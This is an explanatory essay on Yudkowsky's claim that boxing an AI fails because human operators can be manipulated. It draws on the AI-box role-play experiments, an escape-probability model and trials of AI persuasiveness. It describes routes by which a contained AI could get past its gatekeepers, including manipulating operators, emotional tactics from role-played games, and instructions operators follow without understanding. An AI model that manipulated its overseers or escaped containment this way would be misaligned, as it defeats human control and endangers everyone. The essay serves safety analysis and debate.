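# Item 36 of Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities": why boxing an AI may fail through its human operators

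## What item 36 claims

AI boxing is a proposal for using an AI that might be dangerous. The AI runs on an isolated computer and can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. Its operators run it, read its output and decide what to do with it. A person who alone can decide to let the AI out is called the gatekeeper. Boxing is attractive because nobody can be sure that an AI shares its makers' goals. An AI whose goals conflict with theirs is misaligned, and the hope is that a box would keep even a misaligned AI harmless while people used its answers.

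Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than twenty years that the human operators are the weak part of an AI box. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, introduces him as an influential co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, subtitled "A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the thinking people can. The list is still a common point of reference. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), for example, uses it as the baseline for measuring what the field has achieved since.

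Item 36, on boxing, comes at the end of a group of "miscellaneous unworkable schemes", just after two items on playing several AIs off against each other. MIRI later published an edited version of the list that stops numbering at 36 and keeps the item's wording. Here, as in the rest of the list, Yudkowsky is predicting what will fail in practice, on the first try that matters. He says in the preamble that he is not calling anything impossible in principle, and that a century of unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve these problems.

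### Air conditioners and minds

The item is a single paragraph that opens with an analogy. Yudkowsky says that people in the thirteenth century who were shown the design of an air conditioner would not be able to work out why cold air comes out. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone who does not know how pressure and temperature are related could not tell from the design why a room would get colder. Yudkowsky calls such a design "magic" because it works through laws the onlooker does not know, so seeing all of it does not help them understand why it works.

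He gives a fuller version in *strong uncontainability*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment (the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend). In this version, the onlooker is an intelligent person from the tenth century who understands the problem of a hot house and can think of solutions, such as moving somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. More cleverness of the same kind would not lead him to the idea of an air conditioner. Even if he happened on the exact blueprint, he would have no reason to expect it to work.

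Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as it did. A weaker player therefore cannot foresee its moves, but knows the rules and recognises checkmate when it comes. In the air conditioner example, people fail at recognition as well as prediction. If an AI could manipulate people in a way they couldn't recognise, a colleague reading over the operator's shoulder would be poor protection, because the colleague could read the sentence that manipulated the operator and see nothing wrong with it.

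A lot depends on whether the human mind permits such magic. Yudkowsky thinks it does. He says we understand thought and brains very poorly, and he lists optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages as signs of this. Two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. A bright light leaves an afterimage long after it has gone out. In both cases an input has an effect that the person did not choose and cannot remove by knowing about it. Hypnosis, psychosis and mania are bigger effects, in which the same brain comes to believe or do quite different things. *Strong uncontainability* adds that the ways people have found to exploit human psychology often came as a surprise, which is some reason to think there are more to find.

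These examples support only part of the argument. They make it plausible that brains have regularities their owners do not know about, but not that text on a screen could exploit one to get an AI released. An illusion changes how a line looks but does not make the viewer take a particular action. Psychosis and mania do change what people do, but nobody knows how to produce them in a chosen person with a few pages of text, let alone how to produce one particular decision. Item 36 states an expectation that such an exploit exists but does not describe a mechanism.

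The AI would also have to know the regularities. The engineers who built air conditioners could draw on centuries of experiments on gases, but a boxed AI cannot run experiments on people at will. Other items in *AGI Ruin* suggest where its knowledge might come from. In item 1, Yudkowsky argues that minds much smarter than ours would need less evidence than we do to reach a given conclusion. In item 10, he notes that developers train their systems on terabytes of Internet text. That text includes an enormous record of what people say to each other and how they respond.

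### Why tic-tac-toe is safe

Yudkowsky allows one kind of exception. A superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all thinking, might be unable to beat a person at "logical tic-tac-toe". *Logical game* defines a logical game as one in which the rules are the only laws of physics and the universe contains only the board and the two players. Nobody can bribe the opponent, drug him or move the pieces while he looks away.

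Under those conditions tic-tac-toe is safe because a person can search all of it. The board has nine squares, and each is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and many of those never occur in play. Score every finished game +1 if crosses has won, −1 if noughts has won and 0 for a draw. Then work backwards. A position with crosses to move gets the highest score among the positions that crosses can reach from it, and a position with noughts to move gets the lowest:

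- v(s) = max v(s′) when crosses is to move
- v(s) = min v(s′) when noughts is to move

Here s′ runs over the positions one move after s. The empty board has value 0, so each side has a way of playing that never loses, and correct play by both ends in a draw. The calculation covers every reply the opponent could make, so even a superintelligence could not find a way to beat correct play.

Arbital's *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and what we know of its workings does not let us easily rule things out. The entry ranks some examples from least to most rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess and Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a real game has surroundings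 that a player can use. In Arbital's example, the computer can only draw on the board, but it turns some of its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives a longer list of such strategies for chess, including offering candy as a bribe and trying to cause a memory error in the opponent.

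An operator's mind would be as safe as the small board if people could check every message the AI might send, or if they understood the mind well enough to make that search unnecessary. They can't check every message, because 26 letters and a space allow 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, messages of a hundred characters, and an operator's response to any of them depends on the earlier conversation and on how well the operator slept. Nor do they understand the mind as well as chemists understand chemical reactions. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. *Strong uncontainability* counts this kind of knowledge as a good argument against expecting magic, but psychology has nothing comparable.

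One could also leave the AI as it is and restrict its output channel. Arbital's *Boxed AI* says the central difficulty of boxing is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change larger events. A system that reports only whether a theorem chosen in advance has a proof in standard set theory might meet the first requirement, but nobody knows how to use its reports to save the world.

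Yudkowsky ends item 36 by saying that the human operators "are not secure systems", a phrase from computer security. A secure system keeps to its rules whatever input an attacker sends it. A tic-tac-toe player with a complete table of correct moves is secure in this sense. An operator who would refuse 999,999 messages out of a million is still insecure, because an attacker doesn't send messages at random but looks for the one that works. A weak attacker may never find it, which is why Yudkowsky concludes that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs".

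### What the other items supply

Taken alone, item 36 gives little detail on how operators might fail and none on what an AI would do after getting past them. It also doesn't explain why anyone would need an AI too powerful for a box to contain.

Yudkowsky deals with the first gap in item 20, where he describes human operators as "fallible, breakable, and manipulable" in a discussion of training. Developers often train an AI on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters make systematic, predictable errors. The best model of how people will rate an answer therefore includes their mistakes. An AI that had learned such a model would know which false or harmful answers its raters tend to approve, which would help it manipulate them. On this account, an AI could manipulate its operators by exploiting their predictable errors, without inducing hypnosis or mania.

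In item 3, Yudkowsky argues that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", since an AI that is both misaligned and dangerous leaves nobody to try again. In case (d), he counts an AI as dangerous if it is "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way causal channel with humans, authorised or not. A chat window is such a channel, so an AI of this kind is dangerous even in a box. Engineers normally find out how strong a container is by seeing what breaks it, but on his account people could not learn from a failure to contain this AI.

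Item 2 covers what happens next. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", will not find it hard to reach overwhelming power without human infrastructure. In his example, an AI e-mails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody who has no idea an AI is involved to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines. This AI already has Internet access, so the example starts after a box would have failed, and Yudkowsky does not say how much bandwidth is "medium". He is more cautious in item 10, which is closer to the boxed case, where he writes that being able to produce outputs that humans look at is "probably" enough for an AI much smarter than humans.

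Yudkowsky grants in item 36 that a box can hold a weak AGI, but he argues in items 5 to 7 that building weak AGIs and boxing them would not be enough. In item 5 he says that a weak, safe system does nothing to stop the next developer from building a stronger one. He compares it to a sponge, which is also perfectly safe but does not stop anybody. In item 6 he argues that whoever has AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", his term for a use of AI strong enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI, though he does not recommend this and calls it a mild overestimate of what is necessary. He adds in item 7 that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On AGI Ruin*, writing that "Weak systems won't get it done." Critics dispute all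 three items, and the case for boxing as a serious plan depends largely on whether Yudkowsky or his critics are right.

### A modest reading and a strong one

Yudkowsky does not say how weak an AGI must be to count as "relatively weak." His sentence about tic-tac-toe and minds concerns a superintelligence, but his conclusion covers every AGI that is not relatively weak. A wide range of systems falls between relatively weak and superintelligent, such as one that equals good human scientists but is well short of superintelligence. The air-conditioner comparison does not settle whether boxing would fail for these systems. He comes closest to a threshold in item 10, where he says that anything "substantially smarter than you" poses a threat. Arbital notes that an AI less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among strategies that people handle badly, which could lower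 the threshold. If "weak" simply means weak enough for the box to hold, the conclusion is true by definition.

Let M be the lowest level of capability at which an AI could get past its operators through the channel they allow it, and let P be the lowest level at which an AI could perform a pivotal act, or do something else important enough to justify building it.

On a modest reading, item 36 claims only that M exists, meaning that some sufficiently capable AI could get past its operators. This requires that some sequence of messages that fits through the channel would lead the operators to release the AI or do its bidding, and that some possible AI could find that sequence. Both premises are easy to believe, since people fall for fraudsters every day. In Yudkowsky's role-played experiment of 2002, at least two gatekeepers let out a human playing the AI, according to The Spectator. That result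 bears mainly on this modest reading. A supporter of boxing can accept the reading because M could still lie far above P, and an AI between the two levels would be strong enough to be worth having but too weak to talk its way out.

The strong reading claims that M is no higher than P, so every AI capable enough to matter could get past its operators. This requires three assumptions beyond the two modest premises. First, items 5 to 7 must be right that only something on the scale of a pivotal act matters, since a lower P would leave room for useful boxed systems. Second, skill at manipulating people must arrive no later than the skills that a pivotal act requires. Third, precautions such as extra reviewers or very short conversations must not raise M by much.

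The premise about timing is the least secure of these, because an AI might be brilliant at chemistry but clumsy with people. Yudkowsky comes closest to ruling that out in item 8, where he argues that abilities generalise, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones. But designing a molecule and winning over a suspicious operator are much less alike than driving a red car and driving a blue one. Researchers can measure how persuasive AIs are and how fast that is changing.

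Yudkowsky has since put less weight on manipulation. He and Nate Soares return to boxing in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still think a sufficiently smart AI "likely could" manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but they say readers mistake this for their main point. They imagine an AI that may talk only to Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. To build what no human could have invented, Alice must carry out many steps she does not understand. She then acts in the physical world on the AI's behalf, and the AI does not have to persuade her, since the purpose of the project was to follow its instructions. If that is right, the strong conclusion can hold even where M is very high, because an operator who is immune to persuasion still cannot tell what she is building.

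## The AI-box experiment

### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, described an earlier version of the scenario with Alice, who does an AI's work for it by following its instructions. He was replying to Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use the results. *The Coming Technological Singularity* calls confinement "intrinsically impractical". Vinge asks readers to imagine that they cannot leave their house and have only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he says, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

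At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" because the prisoner thinks faster than the masters but is no cleverer. But the prisoner also waits nearly two years for each minute of the masters' reactions, and so learns very slowly what will fool them. Vinge also assumes that some useful advice would free the prisoner if followed, and that the masters would follow it without noticing this danger.

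Since people need some output from the AI, developers could instead limit its input, perhaps by running it in a simulated world and never talking to it. They would be trying to keep it ignorant of people, so that it lacks the knowledge it needs to manipulate them. This would rule out the current practice of training on Internet text.

### The challenge

Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, opens with a conversation he evidently expected his readers to recognise. An advocate of boxing proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with one channel to its programmers. A sceptic answers that this "might work if you were talking about dumber-than-human AI", but that a transhuman AI, which thinks better and faster than people, would simply convince them to let it out, because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky was therefore already limiting boxing to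 weak AI, and applying the computer-security term "secure" to humans, twenty years before item 36. He left open what would happen with an AI about as clever as a human.

The advocate still insists, "I can always just say no." The sceptic then proposes a test in which they talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with the sceptic as the AI and the advocate as the gatekeeper. The advocate may resolve in advance to believe anything. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the sceptic pays the advocate ten dollars.

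In a reply on the list, Yudkowsky explained that people kept telling him they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them it was friendly. They said they could not imagine anything it could say to convince them against their will, and he wanted to show that they were wrong about this. A single release achieves this modest aim for one person, because it shows that failing to imagine a persuasive argument does not guarantee that the person will never meet one.

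### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules, the two-hour minimum and secrecy. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol for later players, and says he had already followed its rules for the AI player in those first games.

The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, where the only stake is the sum the AI player pays after failing. Inside the story, the AI player may promise, threaten and lie without limit. To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to "really, voluntarily" let the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept blueprints for a nanotechnology device or to grant limited Internet access doesn't count either, though Yudkowsky concedes that a real AI could obviously use either to escape.

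An AI player therefore cannot win this game by giving the kind of helpful advice Vinge described. One first-time AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, repeatedly checking with colleagues and finding that some test was illegal. By then the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and the gatekeeper had agreed to release nanobots of its design into the atmosphere. Those concessions might have satisfied a real AI, even though they did not win the game.

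The gatekeeper may refuse for good reasons, bad reasons or none, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking and paying attention until the time is up. The gatekeeper may not threaten at the start to destroy the AI's hardware if it argues for its freedom. The gatekeeper decides alone, with no committee or real friends to consult, and has the physical power and the social right to open the box.

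Some of the rules excuse the AI player from feats that only a superintelligence could perform. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also decides the results of any test or inspection of the AI. This is a considerable advantage, because operators in a real laboratory could test the cure on mice themselves. The gatekeeper's protection is the right to disregard the evidence, however good it looks.

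When one list member objected that the AI player could lie about keeping to the rules, Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper settles disputes and has to announce the release. The AI player could therefore cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent would itself be informative. Yudkowsky also warned against confusing the experiment with ordinary role-playing. Role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, he wrote, but in the experiment it would have been "a fair answer to the question" if the AI had no chance of winning.

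### The games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for ten dollars and against David McFadzean that July for twenty. Both let him out. McFadzean had not given way by the end of the required two hours and could have stopped then and collected his money, but he kept talking. Yudkowsky recalled that the conversation lasted about four hours.

After that, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to try the experiment on them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. These opponents struck him as curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He then stopped, saying he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who released him in the first of these games later wrote that they had intended to be indifferent to the money,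 and predicted that Yudkowsky would not beat anyone with a real motive to win.

The most active later player went by the name Tuxedage. After losing as the AI in January 2013, Tuxedage declared that winning was "ridiculously easy", and tried to prove it that September. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage, as gatekeeper, kept an opponent called Fjoelsvider in the box and then, as the AI, persuaded one called SoundLogic to open it. The rules for the SoundLogic game were stricter than Yudkowsky's, barring the gatekeeper from answering every message with "k" or looking at other websites. Tuxedage advises AI players to write a script beforehand, keep up the pace and work on the gatekeeper's emotions. By the end of the year Tuxedage claimed three wins and three losses, which fits the games played as the AI.

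In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper who had no money at stake describes releasing an AI player called Ra.

| AI player | Games | Released | Not released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, higher stakes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This table can't be used to estimate a success rate, because it contains games that somebody thought worth reporting, and an uneventful game in which the gatekeeper kept refusing is less likely to be written up. Tuxedage knew of many other games and described an AI victory as "definitely the exception", adding that gatekeepers should win by default. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true release rate, given three releases in five games, would run from about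 15% to 95%.

### Just saying no

Many people who hear of the experiment react as the advocate in the dialogue did. They don't see how anyone could lose as the gatekeeper, who can type "no" every few minutes, think about something else, and take the money.

This is correct as a point about computer security, because a gatekeeper who would answer "no" to every possible message is secure, however clever the AI is.

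But a person who resolves to be such a system still reads the messages and can change their mind. According to Yudkowsky, both of his 2002 opponents had said that they could not imagine what would persuade them, and both had a small financial incentive to hold out. Some players also took part because they wanted to see what the other side would come up with, so they were not really committed to ignoring it. SoundLogic gave this reason for playing, explaining that being unable to imagine the arguments felt like a gap in one's knowledge.

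The people Yudkowsky was answering intended to release the AI once it had convinced them that it was safe. A gatekeeper in that plan must accept a good enough case, and a misaligned AI can try to imitate the case that a safe one would make. If the gatekeeper will refuse whatever the AI says, the builders don't need a gatekeeper and can build a box with no way to let the AI out. I. J. Good's old hope that a machine might tell people how to control it, which Vinge quotes, has the same problem, since people would have to decide whether to believe the machine.

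A supporter of boxing can accept all this and plan to use the AI's answers without ever releasing it. Refusing to release the AI is consistent with that plan, but the danger then lies in the answers. The experiment provides little evidence about that danger because Yudkowsky deliberately excluded escapes through the AI's answers. He did suggest a variant in which the AI also wins if a third-party judge finds that the gatekeeper has accepted a Trojan Horse, a gift that would secretly free the AI.

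The lack of time to reflect is a more damaging objection, and the SoundLogic game supports it. When other readers asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the release, SoundLogic was uncertain at first and then answered, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." SoundLogic described a phase of wanting to let the AI out that had lasted quite a while. A rule that nobody may open the box until a week after deciding to, with no contact with the AI in between, might well have outlasted that phase. A laboratory would lose very little by waiting a week, but in the game the AI player can end the wait by typing that the week is over.

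Another obvious precaution is to have a committee decide whether to release the AI. Yudkowsky lists several committee versions of the experiment for others to try, saying he did not have time to run them himself. In one, a majority must agree to the release. In another, the AI can approach members in secret, and each member may report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or not. These versions matter more for a real project than another one-on-one experiment would, since hardly anyone designing a serious box would give one person sole power to open it during a conversation.

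### What the secret conversations could hide

Yudkowsky keeps the conversations secret because he doesn't want everyone to read a transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. His concern is reasonable, because an AI player picks arguments to suit a particular gatekeeper and might use quite different ones on someone else. A reader who finds the arguments weak has learned only that those arguments fail on that reader.

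Because the logs are secret, outsiders cannot tell what kind of persuasion worked. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, wondered in 2002 how committed the gatekeepers had really been, and what they thought would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and supply reasons for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time. In the SoundLogic game, a third person read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes outright fraud unlikely in that case, but others still cannot tell why the gatekeeper gave in.

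Readers have long suspected that the AI player won by arguing that the result would be public, and that a release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. A gatekeeper who cared about those dangers might then open the box. If this is what happened, the games are not evidence about real boxes, because a real gatekeeper who thought the AI dangerous could not reduce the danger by releasing it.

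It is arguable whether the rules allow this appeal. The protocol bars the AI player from using "real-world considerations" but lets the gatekeeper step out of character, and some readers think this allows both players to do so. Yudkowsky has denied using any clever trick or violating the spirit of the test, saying that he "just did it the hard way". He also had a policy of playing only against people who favoured boxing, and letting him out would publicly undermine their own proposal. That makes the publicity explanation less likely, but a gatekeeper might still lose faith in boxing during the conversation and then want to warn others.

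The players were also unusual in that they had volunteered, came from a small community that already took superintelligence seriously, and found long arguments about it interesting. People with less patience for such arguments might be harder to persuade, but the staff of a project that boxes an AI might resemble these volunteers fairly closely.

Those who find the releases impressive argue that if a human with a keyboard got out in a few hours, a superintelligence, with far more skill at the same task, should find it easier. This argument works only if a real AI could use the human's method, which is why the publicity explanation matters. The stakes also differ. Russell risked ten dollars and some embarrassment, while a real gatekeeper might believe that everyone's life depended on the answer. But a real AI could offer real cures and make real threats. Yudkowsky did worse in the series played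 for more money, though three games are too few to show that money was the reason.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Let M be the lowest level of capability at which an AI could talk its way out. If the releases were genuine, they suggest that M may be no higher than the level of a persuasive human when a single gatekeeper spends hours alone with the AI and can open the box on the spot. Delays and committees could make M much higher, but the players did not test them.

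### A hundred conversations

Suppose that such precautions bring the chance of release down to 1% per conversation. A useful AI would have many conversations. If each has the same chance p of ending in a release, and they are independent, the chance of at least one release in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes one half at the 69th conversation. Cutting p to 0.001 lowers the probability to about 10% for a hundred conversations, but it is again about 63% for a thousand.

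The 63% figure assumes that conversations are independent, so a refusal in one doesn't change the chance of a release in the next. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred would always release the AI and the other ninety-nine never would. A project that draws a new gatekeeper at random for each of a hundred conversations still has a 63% chance of a release, while one that keeps the same randomly chosen gatekeeper has a 1% chance, however long it runs. Uncertainty about p can also lower the figure. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, its average is still 1%, but the chance of a release within a hundred conversations falls to about 43%.

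The same assumption makes committees look safer than they are. If three gatekeepers must all agree to release the AI, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving in, they would release it one time in a million. But the three hear from the same AI and talk to each other, and weaknesses they share make a joint mistake more likely than that. In repeated conversations, shared weaknesses usually have the opposite effect and lower the 63%. The value of p may also change over time, because an AI that remembers its failures may get better at persuading, while operators who have seen a few attempts may grow warier.

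They may also end the series. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of being obvious enough that the operators shut the AI down for good, and that otherwise it tries again, as often as it likes. Its overall chance of getting out is then

p / (p + d(1 − p))

If p is 1%, the total risk is about 2% when operators notice half of the failed attempts and about 9% when they notice one in ten. If the AI manipulates people in a way they cannot recognise, as in the air-conditioner example, d is zero. The formula then gives a total risk of 1 for any p above zero, meaning the AI eventually gets out.

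## How far an AI could persuade people

The value of p depends on how persuasive the AI is. Nobody can measure that for an AI that does not exist yet, but people have long argued about how far words alone can persuade someone, and researchers have run large experiments with existing AIs.

### Grades of persuasion

Superpersuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions far more effectively than the most persuasive humans can. Disputes about whether it is possible often go unresolved because one side is thinking of a brilliant salesman and the other of mind control. There are several levels of ability in that range, and the case that an AI could reach each one is different.

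The lowest grade is an AI that persuades less well than a friend or a competent salesman. Existing AIs are at least this persuasive. They might stay near this level because people know they are talking to an AI. A user who ignores a chatbot's request for flowers on Mother's Day can just close the laptop, but a mother who gets no flowers will still be hurt the next time they meet.

An AI at the next level would be as persuasive as an ordinary person who really wants something. Most people spend very little time practising persuasion, so an AI that has learned from everything written on the subject could plausibly match them. The main reason for doubt is that much human persuasion is really exchange. A car dealer can offer a test drive and an employer can offer a salary, but intelligence alone doesn't provide money or companionship. A boxed AI can still bargain with the answers its operators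 built it to get.

Charismatic leaders are more persuasive than ordinary people and can get followers to devote their lives to a cause. A few humans have managed this, so it is possible, but they may owe more to circumstances than to skill. Dictators had rallies and a poster on every street corner, which an AI in a box would not have. Rasputin, the faith healer at the court of the last Russian tsar, didn't need them because he had access to one frightened family. His influence came largely from the tsarina's belief that he could help her sick son. An AI that offers medical advice to an operator with a sick child would be in much the same position.

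An AI might surpass any known human at persuasion by tailoring a leader's appeal to each of millions of people at once. A box prevents this by limiting whom the AI can talk to. A boxed AI might instead be hypnotic, getting people to do things they would never normally do by means that nobody understands. People sometimes act out of character, and an AI might work out why. But hypnotists need a willing and suggestible subject, they can't make that subject do anything they like, and some hypnosis may be people playing along. Moving from willing subjects to unwilling ones could be very hard, just as it is much harder to sell a car to somebody who didn't come to buy one.

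The highest grade is arbitrary control, in which the right words or noises make a person do anything the body can do. Some brain state precedes every action, so this would require text that can produce a chosen state. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on neurons altered to respond to it. Attackers who know the internal numbers of an artificial neural network can build innocent-looking inputs that force a particular output. But nobody has the equivalent numbers for an operator's brain, and a seizure is far cruder than a decision to open a box. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

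Yudkowsky's comparison with the air conditioner suggests the hypnotic and controlling grades of persuasion, but an AI may need much less to get out of a box. If one operator can open the box alone, an AI as persuasive as a charismatic human might succeed given months of contact. Item 36 could therefore be true of boxes even if Caplan is right about the ten words.

### The room above human persuaders

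Sceptics give an evolutionary reason to doubt that an AI could be much more persuasive than the best humans. Our ancestors' success depended partly on winning others over and on not being fooled, whereas they gained no comparable advantage from proving theorems. Humans may therefore be close to the limit of how well any mind can persuade or resist persuasion. If so, AI should surpass people in mathematics long before it surpasses them in persuasion, which would strengthen the case for boxing.

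However, evolution shaped these defences in small groups that met face to face. It did not prepare anyone for a tireless conversation partner that has read much of what people have ever written. An AI also doesn't have to beat the best human at any single skill. No one person has a lawyer's command of the facts, a confidence trickster's nerve and a close friend's patience. A system that had all three would be more persuasive than any individual human, even if each skill was only at a human level.

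A slight advantage in persuasion may also be enough. A likeable AI that isn't especially cunning could attract a few talented people who like it more than they like each other. They could then plan its escape and do the technical work themselves.

Another sceptical argument is that persuasion provokes counter-persuasion. In 2025 a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, opened a market on whether other users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". For a month both sides pleaded, threatened and bribed, each responding to the other's efforts. He gave in after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity and one of them had made the outcome part of a bet with his son. Money was a large part of what persuaded him, which supports the view that persuasion is largely exchange. But he changed his mind despite being forewarned and having made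 a public commitment.

People who argue against an AI can help protect its operator from being persuaded, but a boxed AI that talks to one person in private faces no such opposition unless the project pays someone to provide it. Some pressure also grows without provoking resistance, as when one guest urges a friend to drink and soon everyone else at the table joins in.

Prisons are perhaps the best evidence for the sceptics. Inmates have years to persuade their guards to let them out and strong reasons to try, but very few succeed. This suggests that an institution can hold a human-level persuader. It is weaker evidence that an institution could hold a better persuader, or one whose guards were there to get its advice.

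### What the trials found

Some early studies found AI at least as persuasive as humans, while others found it less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. One weakness of the early studies was that the human persuaders often had little reason to try.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 others to act as persuaders. They paid both groups for success. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

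In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of their answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when humans argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did, a drop about twice as large.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point per question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way had no such effect. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found a significant lead over humans only in deception.

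Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the trial in *Import AI 414* under the headline "Superpersuasion is here". That goes too far, because most people still rejected the wrong answers, and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so outperforming them doesn't show that an AI is superhuman at persuasion.

One trial addressed the complaint about weak opponents by including experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The top persuaders could win up to £1,000. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to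 100 before and after a chat, which had a median length of 14 minutes. The effects below are relative to a chat about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
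| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best of the 275 people had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same analysis, so the AI was about 40% more persuasive on this task. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This partly supports the sceptics, and nothing in the results suggests that the AI used methods people couldn't understand. But people could hardly tell which of its claims were false, and inaccurate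 claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

A larger trial from the previous year supports the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use any of the psychological techniques tested, such as storytelling or appeals to the listener's own moral values. Giving them personal information about the listener increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. If persuasion depended on weaknesses particular to each person, this information should have helped more. However, the researchers supplied only things like age, politics and a short statement of opinion, and an AI could learn much more about an operator in six months.

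The 2025 trial also gives some idea of how fast persuasiveness might grow. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times the computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. Differences in the later stages of training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o differing by 3.5 points. In another test, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, then had it choose among a dozen or more candidates at each turn. This crude way of rehearsing arguments on a simulated listener added 2.3 points to the weaker, openly available models but only about 0.6 to the leading ones. The most persuasive combination the researchers could identify had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They note that some theories of communication predict hard psychological limits, but their data do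 not show where such limits would lie.

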